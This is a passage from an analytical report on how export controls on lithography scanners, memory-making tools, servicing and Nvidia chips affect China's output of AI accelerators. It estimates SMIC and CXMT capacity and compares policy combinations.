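The published yields for SMIC are in the same range. Industry insiders now put the yield from multi-patterning at about 40%. An older estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was 20% for fully functional 7 nm chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. SMIC's yield may not have doubled, because the two estimates may refer to dies of different sizes, and the older one excludes partly defective dies, which a chip designer can often sell after switching off the broken sections.

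Epoch AI classes N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, as 7 nm and puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, covers a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that also describes N+3 as 7 nm-class. The teardown found continued progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency.

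SMIC is also developing a 5 nm process. The American Enterprise Institute cites a March 2025 report that this process would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. The next step on SMIC's roadmap, N+4, should raise density by only 20%, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade.

### Working backwards from Huawei's target

Huawei reportedly aims to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At a 40% yield, each wafer would produce 32 good dies if they were all 665 mm², so the target would take 50,000 wafers. If they were all 400 mm², each wafer would produce 57 good dies, and the target would take about 28,000 wafers.

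The 90 scanners bought in 2024 could pattern about 2 million wafers at full speed, so Huawei's target would use 1–3% of that capacity. Two or three scanners running 70% of the time could do all the exposures, though a real fab would spread the layers over more machines. Even with an 18% yield on the larger die, the target would need only about 113,000 wafers.

The same method reproduces a published estimate. CSIS's sources believed that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Wccftech reports that this would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month at a 20% yield. The formula gives 50,000 wafers × 80 dies per wafer × 20% = 800,000 dies a month, or 400,000 accelerators with two dies each.

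*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies per month. This is a slip, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of the larger dies, even if every die works. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the same estimate as several million chips a year, which is consistent with the 7.7 million dies a year that 20,000 wafers a month would produce at a 40% yield.

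The number of scanners in China is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. As the American Enterprise Institute says, China's fleet can almost certainly print Huawei's 1.6 million dies, but a hundredth of the fleet could do so too. The institute cites this capacity as a reason to end sales. However, ending sales would probably have hardly any effect on Huawei's output in 2026, because China already has more than enough machines to print those dies.

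### Why advanced capacity can still be short

People in the industry disagree about whether SMIC has spare capacity. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of that year. Ten months later, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the company's limited 7 nm-class capacity was a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

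The two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of existing capacity. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's output at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output much lower, at fewer than 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chip manufacturer, has reportedly also begun 7 nm production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts only several thousand wafers a month from it by the end of 2026.

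Phone chips take up much of this capacity. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in the Global Times. If each processor had a 137 mm² die and 70% of the dies worked, making them took about 8,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. If SMIC made every die for them at a 40% yield, that would take about 5,000 wafers a month.

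Phones and Huawei's accelerators together would then use about 13,000 wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure for total capacity is right, fewer than 7,000 would be left for all the other Chinese chip designers, which would explain the queue that Liang and Li describe. If the figure from Patel and colleagues is right, more than 40,000 would be left. Whether more tools would mean more AI chips depends on which capacity estimate is right, and the public evidence does not settle that.

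A shortage of advanced capacity may also reflect a lack of tools other than scanners. Even 60,000 wafers a month would occupy only about 45 of the fleet's 340 scanners, if each ran 70% of the time. If SMIC's advanced lines are full, they may well be short of American etching, deposition and inspection tools, which the US has blocked at these fabs. China could also move scanners from other work to advanced production, but memory makers and mature fabs would then lose them.

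### How the answer moves

The first row of the table below covers the whole fleet of 340 scanners. It assumes 275 wafers an hour and 104 exposures per wafer. It also assumes that the scanners run 70% of the time and spend 1% of that time on dies for the Ascend 950, with a 40% yield. The 1% is chosen to roughly match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output and is not an observed figure. Each later row changes one assumption.

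| Assumption | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 million |
| Yield of 20% | 0.8 million |
| Yield of 80% | 3.2 million |
| Scanners run 50% of the time | 1.1 million |
| Scanners run 90% of the time | 2.0 million |
| 5% of scanner time goes to AI dies | 7.9 million |
| 13% of scanner time goes to AI dies | 20 million |

Yield and uptime can each change the estimate by roughly a factor of two at most, while the share of the fleet used for AI chips can change it by more than a factor of ten. The 5% row roughly corresponds to China using all of Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month for AI dies, and the 13% row to China doing so with Patel and colleagues' figure of 60,000. Neither row is a forecast, because no wafers would be left for phone chips and Huawei could not get enough memory for so many accelerators.

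The share of capacity used for AI chips is also the hardest input to observe. A Chinese company can change it by moving machines or reassigning production lines, and neither shows up in ASML's sales figures. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave a fairly small part of its capacity to Ascend dies in 2025 because small phone processors were more profitable, but they thought this could change quickly.

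### From accelerators to a share of world compute

Counting AI chips can be misleading because they differ so much in performance. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, 41% of the Chinese market, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Their share would be much smaller if measured in computing power.

Epoch AI converts each chip into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

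These figures are based on chip specifications, which can overstate actual performance. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, whereas its specifications suggest nearly 80%.

The 1.6 million dies Huawei is targeting would make 800,000 Ascend 950s. These are equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, or just under 2% of Nvidia's output. That fits IAPS's estimate that China will make 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do. Other estimates range from under 1%, in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, to about 5%.

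| Estimate | Output counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | All AI chips that China makes domestically | US companies | 1–2% |
| Perry World House | 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips | Huawei's US competitors | Under 1% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | Under 4% |

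Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which chips they count. Perry World House's figure of 750,000 chips matches Huawei's reported plans for one version of the Ascend 950, so it probably excludes the other version and the 910C. Epoch AI's estimate includes about 510,000 accelerators that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Without them, Huawei's output falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. The share would be even lower if the comparison included Google and other US chip designers.

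The estimates also rest on uncertain production figures. For 2025, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, while Patel and colleagues put Huawei's Ascend shipments alone at 805,000, including accelerators with dies from TSMC. An error of that size could easily move China's share by a percentage point or two, but it could not bring China close to US output. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

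### What easing immersion scanner sales would add

The Netherlands already lets ASML sell some immersion models to China. Easing the restrictions would therefore mean either allowing sales of the newer models that the Dutch have restricted since 2023 or, if the MATCH Act passes, lifting that act's ban.

ASML's production limits how many more machines China could get if the US relaxed its restrictions. The company expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. If China took 70% of them, as it did in 2024, it would gain about 90 a year.

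If Chinese fabs used those 90 scanners as the starting case assumes they use the rest of the fleet, they would add about 420,000 accelerators a year, equivalent to 1% of Nvidia's compute in 2026. But the fabs could already make that many more accelerators by giving AI dies a little more time on their existing scanners, so easing restrictions on immersion scanner sales would probably add very few AI chips in the near term. The scanners would help memory makers more, and memory output affects how many accelerators Huawei can finish.

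The effect could grow later in the decade. According to HeadTopics' *ASML und China*, a German news summary, the broker Bernstein expects China's capacity for memory and advanced logic to rise 3.7-fold between 2026 and 2030. Bernstein estimates that this growth requires about 150 immersion scanners in 2025–26, 220 in 2027–28 and 320 in 2029–30. If the United States banned all sales after a 300-day transition, ASML could build about 140 machines before the deadline. Together with some underused machines China already has, these could provide 150–200 for the expansion.

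This would leave China up to 70 scanners short of its needs for 2027–28, but Bernstein still expects China to keep expanding until the end of 2028. In the following two years, China would need another 320 scanners and could get them only from Chinese toolmakers, whose machines are unproven at that scale. Most of the effect of keeping immersion sales open would therefore come after 2028. Bernstein's forecast covers memory as well as logic, so only part of that effect would be on AI processors.

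Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's process will improve little by then, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per accelerator. An accelerator with four dies needs twice as many wafers as one with two, and larger dies lower the yield. Scanner time is plentiful today, but it could become scarce if Huawei follows this plan and gets enough memory.

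Relaxing restrictions on American tools would affect the estimate mainly through yield. CSIS's sources said that SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab had legally obtained the kinds of etching, deposition and inspection equipment that SMIC needs. Wccftech reports that these tools could help SMIC improve its 20% yield. If they raised it to 40%, SMIC could make twice as many working dies without buying another lithography scanner.

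### What easing EUV sales would add

An EUV scanner would change nearly every term in the calculation. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, because they rely on multi-patterning. Saving those hours would help little in a country with spare scanner time, and the larger gains would come from higher yield and transistor density.

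With fewer passes to align, a fab has fewer chances to spoil a layer, so yield could rise from 40% towards the usual 80%. EUV would also let SMIC shrink its transistors. If SMIC eventually matched the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, each die could hold twice as many. Doubling both yield and density would give about four times as much computing power per wafer. This is an upper estimate, because performance doesn't rise exactly in proportion to transistor count.

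EUV would also help Huawei while memory is scarce, because it would allow denser dies that get more computing power out of each memory stack. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's 2026 chips pair 2.7 times as much compute with each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's do. Additional immersion scanners would give Huawei more of the dies it already makes, and many of those would sit unused for lack of memory.

The gain would take years, because SMIC would have to develop a new process around the machines and train people to run them. McGuire thinks that production at 5 nm may also require advanced American etching and deposition tools, so US controls might still hold SMIC back even if the Dutch released EUV scanners. Price would be a smaller obstacle. TrendForce (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts an immersion scanner at nearly $90 million and the most advanced EUV systems at more than $200 million.

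Chipmakers that can buy both EUV and immersion machines are moving towards EUV. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July that EUV is increasingly replacing multi-patterning because a single EUV exposure costs less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Selling China even a few EUV scanners could therefore matter more for its AI chips in the long run than selling it dozens more immersion machines.

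## Finding what else limits Chinese AI chip output

The scarcest of three inputs (processor dies, memory and packaging capacity) sets the number of AI accelerators China can finish:

Accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- processor dies ÷ dies per accelerator
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator
- the number of modules the packaging lines can handle

Easing the controls on one kind of tool adds computing power only if that tool helps make the scarcest input. China has lithography scanner time to spare, and its scarcest input in 2026 is most likely high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

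Prices and Beijing's requests in trade talks both suggest that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Chinese AI chip output. Chinese companies pay up to several times the usual price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. In the 2025 trade talks, Patel and colleagues report, Beijing asked Washington to loosen the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools.

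### CXMT and the memory shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the world's HBM supply. Since December 2024, US rules have barred them from selling China any HBM more advanced than HBM2, which dates from 2016, and have prohibited even HBM2 from going into AI chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the ban took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026.

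After that, China depends mainly on CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. CXMT is booming, but its growth comes from ordinary memory. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They forecast that this will rise to 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026, then to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

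CXMT has good commercial reasons to go slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a higher margin. The company's prospectus for its July share listing includes no HBM project. Selling CXMT more DRAM tools would therefore not automatically produce more AI memory, although Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift more wafers to HBM.

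The other problem is yield. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25%. Reuters' sources give a similar yield of 20–30% for HBM3E, the newer type that CXMT was about to start making in October 2026, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

CXMT has also missed its target of mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026. In April, its orders for materials were still at sample level, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Beijing's own policies may have caused some of the delay. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes it to localisation mandates as well as technical barriers, and a change in US rules would not remove a Chinese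 requirement to buy from domestic suppliers.

### A ceiling on accelerators

The wafer forecast gives a rough upper limit for 2026:

1. **Wafers.** A rate of 30,000 a month would be 360,000 a year, but CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI finds that these two adjustments cut the year's output to a quarter, which leaves the equivalent of 90,000 wafers.
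2. **Dies.** If an HBM die covers 120 mm², an assumption based on the size of foreign HBM3 stacks, a wafer holds about 528. That makes 47.5 million dies, of which 35%, or 16.6 million, work.
3. **Stacks.** At eight dies per stack and a 70% assembly yield, CXMT gets 1.45 million good stacks. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, adds a tenth as many, for a total of 1.6 million.
4. **Accelerators.** Huawei's Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so the memory is enough for 400,000. If 80% survive packaging, China finishes 320,000.

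Huawei has to share CXMT's output with other designers. If it gets 75% of that output and all of XMC's, it could finish about 250,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000. Both estimates start from the same wafer forecast, so they are not independent. Both may be too high, because CXMT was still at the sample stage in spring and wafers started after July will mostly end up in 2027 chips.

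Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, the same 90,000 wafers would support about 910,000 accelerators instead of 320,000.

The ceiling applies only to accelerators that use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 750,000 chips of a version called the 950PR, which it thinks uses a slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. This fits the supply figures better than the account in Tom's Hardware, which describes the 950PR as carrying HBM. With four HBM stacks each, 750,000 chips would need 3 million stacks, nearly twice what China can make. With the slower memory, the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so the 950PR is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers.

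Huawei's use of slower memory also explains why an earlier forecast now looks too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with enough HBM for every processor die, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed a chip that uses it, partly getting around the HBM shortage, and Epoch AI now expects total output to rise in 2026 rather than fall.

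Smuggling relaxes the limit a little further. Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, that smuggled HBM would be enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, one route is to ship partly assembled modules into China and then remove the memory.

### Ten more scanners or more HBM tools

Suppose every accelerator needs HBM, and China's chipmakers can make enough dies for 1.6 million accelerators a year but have enough HBM for only 400,000. The table compares three ways of adding to their equipment, assuming an 80% packaging yield in each case.

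| Change | Dies are enough for | HBM is enough for | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Ten more scanners | 1,650,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| HBM tools for 10,000 more wafers a month | 1,600,000 | 885,000 | 708,000 |
| Better tools that raise HBM die yield from 35% to 50% | 1,600,000 | 571,000 | 457,000 |

The ten scanners would add dies for nearly 50,000 accelerators if the fabs used them as they use the rest of the fleet, but all of those dies would go into storage. Using all ten scanners for AI dies would only add to the stockpile. The HBM tools would add 388,000 accelerators a year, although CXMT would have to divert about 3% of its wafers from ordinary memory. This isn't a machine-for-machine comparison, because there is no good public figure for how many machines 10,000 HBM wafers a month would need.

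This result depends on dies being plentiful. SMIC's smaller customers reportedly wait for capacity on its advanced lines, and if a designer has memory but no dies, more tools at SMIC would immediately increase its chip output. The balance between memory and dies will also shift for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei then pairs more processing power with each gigabyte, SMIC's wafer output could become the limit again.

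### Stacking memory and packaging chips

To build an HBM stack, a factory etches thousands of deep holes through each memory die and fills them with copper to form connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It then thins the wafers, cuts out the dies and bonds them in a stack. In 2024 the US placed export controls on the more advanced TSV tools for all of China, while trying to exempt tools for older chips. Epoch AI's survey of stacking tools suggests the controls are patchy.

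| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling TSVs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting out dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer, copper to copper | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
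| Checking the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

HBM makers commonly use another type of machine, which bonds dies with heat and pressure. Patel and colleagues report that the US restricts the bonders that the South Korean firm Hanmi sells for HBM3, but that older bonders do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese firms, including Naura and Maxwell, are developing their own stacking tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

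Easing controls only on bonders would therefore give CXMT little that it cannot already get or work around. Easing controls on TSV tools would help more, mainly with the filling step, since Tokyo Electron can already supply the etchers. Even if CXMT assembled every stack successfully, its output would rise by only about 43%, from 70 good stacks per 100 to 100. It loses far more at the earlier stage, where 65 of every 100 dies fail.

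Packaging the finished accelerator seems to be the least scarce input. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and these firms have built up skill and capacity. CXMT is adding an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion and aims to finish it around the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 units a month. That matches CXMT's planned HBM output if a unit is a wafer, but if a unit is a single stack, the plant could supply only 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year and would be a bottleneck.

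Packaging tools could matter more around 2030. Huawei plans to stack one processor die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into a module without better lithography. China can buy most of what it needs to stack two layers. The controlled TSV tools become important at three or more layers, which Epoch AI thinks Huawei will need to reach its 2031 density target. Easing controls on these tools in 2027 would therefore have a small effect on AI chips at first and possibly a large one several years later.

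### Etching, deposition and inspection

Better etching, deposition and inspection tools could raise both SMIC's yield of processors and CXMT's yield of HBM dies. Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment and know-how hold back CXMT's yields. Letting CXMT buy American etchers could therefore add more accelerators in the next two years than letting SMIC buy the same etchers.

Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* explains that when fabs use multi-patterning, they measure alignment errors and use the measurements to correct later exposures. A fab with fewer or slower measuring tools finds faults later, after they have spoiled more wafers. CSIS notes that Washington chose many of the tools it restricted in December 2024 to make multi-patterning harder.

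Substitutes for these tools are scarce. McGuire attributes the entire market for measurement and inspection tools to the five big American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. This overstates their share, since Onto and Camtek also sell inspection tools, but neither company is Chinese. Chinese fabs do have older stocks and indirect supplies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by CSIS, argues that a buyer can plausibly order most 7 nm etching, deposition and measuring tools for a 28 nm fab, which makes mature chips, and then use them for advanced ones. Industry sources told CSIS that shell companies had done this for SMIC, Huawei and YMTC.

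The more of this equipment has already reached China despite the restrictions, the less easing them would add. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Easing might at first give CXMT newer models and support for the machines it already owns, and add capacity only once the stockpile runs down.

The effect on memory prices could hinder or help Chinese AI chip production. If CXMT used new tools for ordinary DRAM, it would make more of its most profitable product and no more HBM. But if the extra supply lowered DRAM prices, HBM would become relatively more attractive to make. Nobody has published an estimate of how strong either effect would be.

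### From a tool sale to a finished chip

After a toolmaker builds, ships and installs a machine, the fab runs test wafers for months, adjusting gas flows, temperatures and timings until the machine's output matches that of the rest of the line. If Washington approved a sale to CXMT in January 2027, the machine arrived in July and CXMT needed six months to tune it, production wafers would start in January 2028. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, the first extra accelerators would appear in June 2028, seventeen months after the approval.

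Actual projects have taken that long or longer. CXMT began moving tools into its new Shanghai fab in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production there in 2027. It bought many tools in 2024 but was only starting limited HBM3E production at the end of 2026. XMC has been building a small HBM line since February 2024, and Tom's Hardware could find no confirmed output from it. Chip designers' testing adds further delay. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027 if the tests go well, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

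Finished memory can reach China much faster. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks there in the month between when the 2024 ban was announced and when it took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. At eight stacks each, that was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Letting foreign companies sell HBM to China again could raise Chinese output within months, because the processor dies already exist. But a repeat on that scale is unlikely because the foreign suppliers are short of HBM themselves in 2026.

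Because of this delay, a government that relaxed tool controls for a year and then checked China's chip output would probably see no change. By the time the extra chips appeared, the machines would already be installed in Chinese fabs. Washington can cancel licences for future sales, but it can't take back installed machines, which would add to output for as long as the fabs could keep them running.

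### Parts and servicing

Even nanometre-scale wear can affect chipmaking tools. A scanner's light source fades, its moving stages wear and its lenses slowly change, until the patterns it prints no longer line up. The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site. Other tools depend on vacuum pumps, power generators and gas systems that also need replacing.

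China can still get much of this help from allied companies, though not from American ones. The two are hard to separate because foreign machines contain American parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in 2024 that the company could service its restricted scanners in China, but not with US content.

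Easing the controls on parts or service would raise output faster than easing those on new tools. A missing pump can idle a machine that the fab has already tuned, and a replacement might bring it back in days or weeks. The gain is limited to the output lost to worn or idle machines. There is no public count of the tools in Chinese fabs that are waiting for American parts, so the size of that gain is a guess.

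#### Would a service ban shrink output?

The MATCH Act would make ASML's service in China depend on US permission. A full ban would stop maintenance, software updates and spare parts, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). McGuire expects such a ban to degrade China's advanced production, and thinks that without one China may keep its 7 nm lines going for the foreseeable future. A later IO+ article says yields would suffer after 12–18 months, but gives no source. The figure is plausible, since two or three maintenance visits would be missed in that time.

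Critics reply that Chinese engineers would take over the machines. The lithography specialist @lithos_graphein told the Hindustan Times that the work would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and mine their data. Hardwareluxx finds the argument reasonable, because whoever maintains a scanner learns how it keeps its layers aligned. In The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly says that limits might slow China but would not stop it. His view should be discounted somewhat because ASML has billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, and so should McGuire's, because he has long argued for tighter controls.

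The critics' reply combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that Chinese engineers could keep the existing scanners running. This has a partial precedent. American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs after the 2022 controls, but the American etching and deposition machines there evidently kept running, since McGuire himself says that SMIC's most advanced fab has expanded and improved its yields. He credits allied tools and maintenance, which a MATCH Act ban would remove. Former ASML staff would also know how to do routine work on the scanners, but they would find it much harder to replace a worn lens or laser, or to fix a fault in software they cannot update.

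Chinese fabs could get some parts by stripping other scanners. Advanced logic needs so few of China's scanners that the country could lose much of its fleet before it ran out of machines for AI dies, and output of mature chips would fall first. Alignment is a greater weakness than the number of scanners, because multi-patterned layers tolerate the least drift and a fab cannot make up for a badly aligned scanner by adding another. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT's newest DRAM process uses quadruple patterning, so poorly maintained scanners could also cut the supply of memory dies while HBM is still the scarcest input.

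The other claim is that China would learn to build its own scanners. A service ban would probably speed up work already under way. Chinese companies planned to make five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to figures from The Information cited in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). Even 20 is less than a quarter of the number ASML sold China in 2024. Engineers can take a scanner apart to see what its lenses look like, but they would still have to work out how to grind and polish lenses to the same accuracy.

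A full service ban would probably lower China's advanced chip output for a year or two, starting some months after ASML's last visit, and the loss would shrink as local crews gained experience. The size of the loss is unclear because no large fleet of modern scanners has ever had to run without its maker. Letting ASML keep servicing the scanners would avoid that loss without adding machines. It would also keep ASML's engineers inside the fabs, where they can see which scanners are running, and ASML could still withdraw its engineers later.

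## Judging tool controls together with controls on finished AI chips

Chip controls limit China's computing power only while China cannot make enough accelerators of its own, and tool controls are a large part of why it can't. Estimates of China's lag often assume that tool controls will stay in place. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, puts Chinese output at 1–2% of US production in 2026. According to a footnote, the estimate assumes that the US and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on lithography, etching, deposition and inspection tools. It therefore doesn't show that easing those controls would be harmless.

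### Four combinations of chip and tool policy

Washington can open or close chip sales and tool sales separately, which gives four possible policies. The table follows each for three years from January 2027. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it has the same processing performance as the H100. The figures are illustrative and rest on three assumptions:

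- Chinese fabs make accelerators worth 900,000 H100s a year, about what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, and this stays flat unless tool sales open.
- If chip sales open, 900,000 H200s arrive during 2027 and none later. US licensing policy could allow roughly that many.
- If tool sales open, Chinese output doubles, but only from June 2028, because a new tool takes about seventeen months to lead to finished accelerators.

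| Chip sales | Tool sales | Compute added in 2027 | Compute added by the end of 2029 | Chinese output per year at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 0.9 million | 2.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Open | Closed | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Closed | Open | 0.9 million | 4.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Open | Open | 1.8 million | 5.0 million | 1.8 million |

In 2027, only the chip sales add compute. By the end of May 2029, after a year of doubled output, the tools have added as much compute as the chip sales did, and they continue to add 900,000 H100-equivalents a year.

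Doubling is a generous assumption, even for a broad easing that covers memory, etching and inspection tools. If output rose by only a quarter, the tools would add about 360,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and would not match the chip sales until mid-2032. An easing limited to immersion scanners would probably add very little over these three years.

The volume of chip sales matters even more. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by late December 2025, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting. If Washington dropped its cap and China imported 2 million of them a year, chip sales would add 6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, about four times what the tools would add.

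Easing the tool controls also makes the chip controls less effective, because Chinese fabs can make more chips themselves. If they make 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, refusing to sell China another 900,000 halves the compute it could otherwise add that year. If they make 1.8 million, the same refusal cuts it by only a third.

### How long a chip sale and a tool sale last

A chip sale adds compute as soon as the buyer installs the chips, but the chips then become outdated. Khan and colleagues find that developers have used each recent generation of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. The H200 came out in 2024, so one delivered in 2027 would have about a year of frontier training left by that measure. It would probably stay useful for longer in China, because the alternatives there are weaker. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

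Washington can also stop chip sales at short notice. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with US rules. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* recounts how this suddenly exposed Chinese firms that had built their systems around the H20. Ending tool sales works more slowly, because machines already installed keep running.

This difference matters most if Washington later reverses its policy. Suppose it allowed sales of both tools and chips in January 2027, then banned both again at the end of 2029. China would lose its supply of new H200s, but its fabs would still be making twice as many accelerators as before. If Washington had allowed only chip sales, banning them again would return China to its old rate of growth.

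For the first year or two, though, opening chip sales does more to narrow the American lead than relaxing tool controls. Khan and colleagues estimate that without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21–49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to 1.2–6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with shorter, four-bit numbers, and it is unclear how much developers will use this. With H200s, Chinese labs could build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

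### The January 2026 policy on the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The TPP limit is 21,000. The H200 scores 15,832 and AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores 36,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

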